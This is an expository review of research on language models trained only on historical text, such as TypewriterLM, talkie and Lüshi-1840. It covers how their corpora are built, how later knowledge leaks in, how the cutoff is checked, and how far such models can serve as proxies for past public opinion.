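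Chatbots may also change the human survey results that models are compared with. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that survey participants frequently use chatbots to write their answers. A new model and a new survey would then agree partly because both drew on older models. Daryani and colleagues raise the possibility that models also influence what people actually think. A model's answers about obedience could come closer to the survey results because the model improved, because chatbots wrote some of the survey answers, or because people adopted the model's view. Face-to-face interviews would remove most of the chatbot-written answers. Comparing people who rarely use chatbots with otherwise similar people who use them every day would give some indication of whether models have changed people's views.

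## Models trained only on text from the past

Developers can limit how much a model mixes old opinions with recent ones by training it only on text written up to a chosen date. Like any other model, it stays fixed after training, but here researchers want to study that fixed state. A model trained only on text from before 1914, for example, should contain nothing about the First World War.

In 2024 the psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed using models trained only on historical text to study the psychology of past societies. They called these models Historical Large Language Models, according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*. Researchers can't survey Victorians, but they could put survey questions to a model trained on Victorian text and treat its answers as a substitute.

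Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, objects that these models represent surviving archives, which depend on who could write, which genres they wrote in and what later generations kept. He distinguishes textual, discursive and population-level claims. For obedience, a textual claim might be that advice books printed before 1914 praise it more often than independence. A discursive claim might be that writers of the time treated it as a virtue that needed no defence, and a population-level claim might be that most parents agreed with those writers. A model trained on the advice books gives direct evidence of what they contain, but a claim about parents needs evidence from outside the archive.

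### How developers build them

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, an English model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger English model, whose training text stops at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. Liu (2026) built a model of classical Chinese, described in *Lüshi-1840*.

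| | TypewriterLM | talkie | Lüshi-1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended cutoff | End of 1913 | End of 1930 | Before 1840 |
| Parameters | 7.24 billion | 13 billion | 0.98 billion |
| Training text | 54 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 1.28 billion characters |

These corpora are small and uneven. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 57 times as much text as talkie's developers had. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard Library's book collections, and most of the corpus dates from 1800 to 1900, so an answer from TypewriterLM about obedience would draw mainly on nineteenth-century books. Talkie did not learn only from texts of 1930 either, as Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) points out, so a date limit reduces the mixing of periods but does not eliminate it.

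Every English text in these corpora began on paper, and transcription errors make training less efficient. Levine and colleagues compared models trained with the same computing power on the same historical texts. The model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the machine text with simple rules raised this to 70 percent. Newer transcription systems built on vision-language models make fewer errors, but the researchers found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into old documents.

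### How later knowledge gets in

Catalogue dates can be misleading. Harvard's records may date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a 1913 cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such volumes. Reprints of old books also contain new introductions and footnotes. Talkie's developers filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but an early version could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released version has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations.

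Classical Chinese is harder because the open collections give no publication dates. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. The corpus contained little text from after 1644, apart from scattered nineteenth- and twentieth-century material. When given the list of reign names up to the one current in 1840, the resulting model's top prediction was the first character of the next name, which came into use in 1851.

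Liu then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 date 9,643 books from their titles, categories, lengths and first 160 characters. Liu also deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars. In the model trained on the new corpus, the telltale character fell to 203rd place. A search using signs of late text other than those used in the cleaning still found at least four books that may date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

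Post-training can introduce modern influences, because ready-made examples of questions and answers are modern. Levine and colleagues began with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then trained talkie on ratings by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version answered in lists, like a modern chatbot. Modern moral preferences could enter the same way.

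Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM. Each response in the training examples could use only words from a historical passage, plus common function words such as "the". Modern language models still helped to judge which examples to keep, so the examples could still reflect a modern preference for some old passages over others. A version without post-training is therefore safer for studying values, and can be probed by comparing the probabilities it gives to different continuations.

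### Checking the cutoff

One check measures how improbable a model finds descriptions of events before and after its cutoff:

surprisal = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

Luo and colleagues calculated surprisal for 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. For the period models, surprisal began to rise around the training cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it remained fairly flat.

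They also asked the models to explain and date 1,744 of the events. Talkie was correct on 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff and none after it. The better of TypewriterLM's two post-trained versions was correct on 6.2 percent before and 0.1 percent after. These low scores on later events don't rule out leakage. Talkie scored zero on them even though its developers had found later knowledge in it. TypewriterLM recalled so few early events that it would probably miss most later ones too, even if its training text described them.

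Liu used a history compiled after 1911 that narrates the years from 1645 to 1911 in order, and divided Lüshi-1840's surprisal on the text by that of a modern model. This ratio rose from 0.958 for events up to 1820 to 1.326 for events after 1840, a factor of about 1.38. For four other modern models the factor was between 0.99 and 1.01.

Liu trained smaller models on different corpora to find out what causes the rise. Adding later court records and some other late books, which made the training text 2.7 percent longer, lowered the factor from 1.33 to 1.16. The models with and without this material began to differ in the 1820s, when the added court records start. The test thus shows which sources a corpus contains, and it suggests that Lüshi-1840's coverage ends nearer 1820 than 1840. None of Liu's tests detected the late material still in the corpus.

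Leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts. An answer that mentions the United Nations must draw on text from after 1930, but advice that parents should explain their rules can't be dated this way. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may have entered TypewriterLM without their tests detecting it.

### Prompting, fine-tuning or training from scratch

Training a model only on text from the past would be unnecessary if a modern model could imitate the past well enough. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested this in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, using passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They prompted GPT-4o to continue the passages in the same style, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on about 2,000 period examples, and trained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914.

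Another model estimated when each continuation had been written. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distribution of these dates with the distribution estimated for the real passages. The divergence was 0.310 for GPT-4o with one example in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. It was only 0.006 for GPT-1914 and 0.002 for the fine-tuned model, which means their estimated dates were distributed almost identically to those of the real passages.

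Human readers were harder to fool. The researchers picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. They fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4o mini to answer questions about them. Experts then saw four unlabelled answers to each question and chose the one they thought came from a period source. If the answers had been indistinguishable, each source would have received about a quarter of the choices.

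| Source of the answer | Share of 149 choices |
|---|---|
| Real period text | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% |

Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require training only on text from the period. Their test with readers left out GPT-1914, so it shows a weakness of fine-tuning but not that period training overcomes it. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*. They found that models trained from scratch on separate periods kept those periods more distinct than fine-tuned models did.

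### Chronologic

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has more mixed results. It contains 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, and each prompt includes a context as well as a question. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, from the viewpoint of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist who published a history in 1922. Basu credits Indians themselves, while one of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic, so a model can't identify the right one by period style alone.

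The researchers first measured which answer each open-weight model assigned the highest probability. On questions that call for a short piece of writing, talkie without post-training ranked the real answer first 24.9 percent of the time. A model with the same architecture, trained on modern web text, did so 13.6 percent of the time. On questions that call for a missing phrase or sentence, the figures were 39.5 and 18.2 percent.

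The comparison with the twin is good evidence that period text helps, because the two models had the same training budget. It is less clear how much it helps with attitudes. Style strongly affects the probability of a long answer, so a modern model can rank the right answer too low because it sounds old-fashioned. Each question also had three to seven wrong answers, so random choice would succeed roughly 13 to 25 percent of the time, and talkie's 24.9 percent is not far above chance.

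The researchers then let models answer freely. Claude models judged the content, so the study did not test them. Real period answers average 90 on the scale for the hardest writing questions. A positive date error means the text sounds too recent. The last column shows how closely the text resembles human writing, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Writing score | Date error in years | Resemblance to human text |
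|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, post-trained | 32.9 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

Prompting therefore failed in the 2025 study partly because of GPT-4o's limits. Newer models get the style of a decade nearly right and write much better answers than talkie, but they still exaggerate. Their dialogue has too much "thee" and "thou", and their female characters are too pious, which is an error about values as well as style. The models that reason before answering could often recognise the problem. When they had to choose between a real answer and one of their own weak ones, they picked the real one 71 to 84 percent of the time.

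In another test, the researchers paired GPT-5.4's questions with the wrong contexts. Its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the context affected the answers. But the lower score was still about four fifths of the original, which suggests that much of the score reflects general writing ability or knowledge of the whole century rather than a particular viewpoint.

For a cultural probe, a model's probabilities matter more than fluent answers. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability a model assigns to it changes as the prompt names different dates, countries and genres. This could show whether a demand for obedience was more typical of a sermon from 1850 than of a novel from 1920. They do not think any of the models they tested is good enough for this yet.

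### Time Machine experiments

Period models can also serve as the stimulus in experiments on living people. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied the common belief that people used to be more moral. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict how it would judge four practices, drawn from a list that included the death penalty and paid work by married women. Before and after this task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

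The average rating of people from 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Ratings of people today barely changed in either group. The perceived moral decline shrank by 0.79 points more with talkie than with GPT-5.5 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15).

This is solid evidence that contact with talkie changed participants' opinions, at least for a few minutes, but weak evidence that the cutoff itself was responsible. Talkie is also smaller and less capable than GPT-5.5, and participants knew they were dealing with a model from 1930. Yakura and colleagues recommend talkie's modern twin as a better control. The practices were also ones on which many people today think the past was harshest, and the two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Participants may have lowered their ratings of kindness and honesty because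 of what talkie wrote about race or sex.

The experiment doesn't show what people believed in 1930 either. Participants were scored against one stored answer for each practice, even for the physical punishment of children, on which talkie gave different answers when asked repeatedly. The researchers compared talkie's usual verdicts on eight of the practices with the oldest available polls, and the verdicts matched the polls on five. Coin tosses would match on five or more 36 percent of the time. Some of the polls date from decades after 1930, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed.

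### An old cutoff as a natural experiment

A recent training cutoff can also be useful. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024), the source of the GPT-3 forecast of partisan arguments over COVID-19 mentioned earlier, relied on the model's training text ending before the pandemic. A model trained on later text could reproduce the arguments from articles that reported them, but a correct forecast by GPT-3 had to come from older associations, such as those between party, trust in government and personal freedom. OpenAI did not choose the cutoff for this purpose, which makes the study a natural experiment.

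Telling a current model to ignore everything after 2019 is a poor substitute for training a model only on earlier text. Yakura and colleagues cite evidence that such instructions do not reliably exclude later knowledge, especially when it affects an answer only indirectly.

Even with an old cutoff, hindsight can enter through the prompt. The researcher has to describe the new event, and someone who already knows how the parties divided may choose words that give the answer away. A forecast is also more informative if it beats a simple rule, such as that Republicans oppose new government mandates and Democrats support them. With today's models, researchers could avoid hindsight by registering their prompts and forecasts for the next WVS wave before anyone has seen its results. This would also show whether the models predict change or repeat the previous wave, which the studies of temporal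 lag could only examine in retrospect.

### Missing writers and missing surveys

A date limit can keep later text out of the training data, but people who left no writing will still be missing from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenth of adults wrote 95 percent of the surviving text, and that 40 percent of that group put obedience first, compared with 70 percent of everyone else. A model that reproduced the average of the text would give 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 70, or 41.5 percent. The true figure for the population would be 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 70, or 67 percent.

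In an interview with Scientific American, Varnum suggested fine-tuning the models or weighting their responses to account for such biases, and checking the results against other historical records. Weighting would correct the bias in the example if researchers could identify the remaining 5 percent of the text and if its authors were typical of the other nine tenths of adults. A farm labourer whose autobiography ended up at Harvard was probably not typical. Weighting also cannot correct for the absence of groups that left no writing.

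A model trained on a small corpus may also misunderstand a question and give an answer that looks like an attitude. Luo and colleagues tested models' understanding with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, where guessing would score 25 percent. TypewriterLM got 36.2 percent right in modern English and 40.0 percent when the questions were rewritten in an older style. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent with the older wording. Some of a period model's apparent weakness therefore comes from the wording, so researchers should rewrite WVS questions in the language of the model's period before using them.

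The lack of surveys is the hardest gap to fill. Gallup's polls began in 1935, so no representative survey can confirm what the answers of a model with a cutoff of 1840 or 1913 suggest about public opinion. Luo and colleagues mention Ranke-4B, a family of models by economic historians with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The later versions overlap with the first decade of polling, so researchers could ask them Gallup's questions and compare the answers. They would have to avoid poll results that newspapers printed at the time, since the models may have learned these directly. A good match would show that the published text of the 1940s is a usable guide to opinion in that decade. Applying the method to 1850 would still require assuming that published text was related to public opinion in roughly the same way as it was 90 years later, although far fewer people could read and write in 1850.
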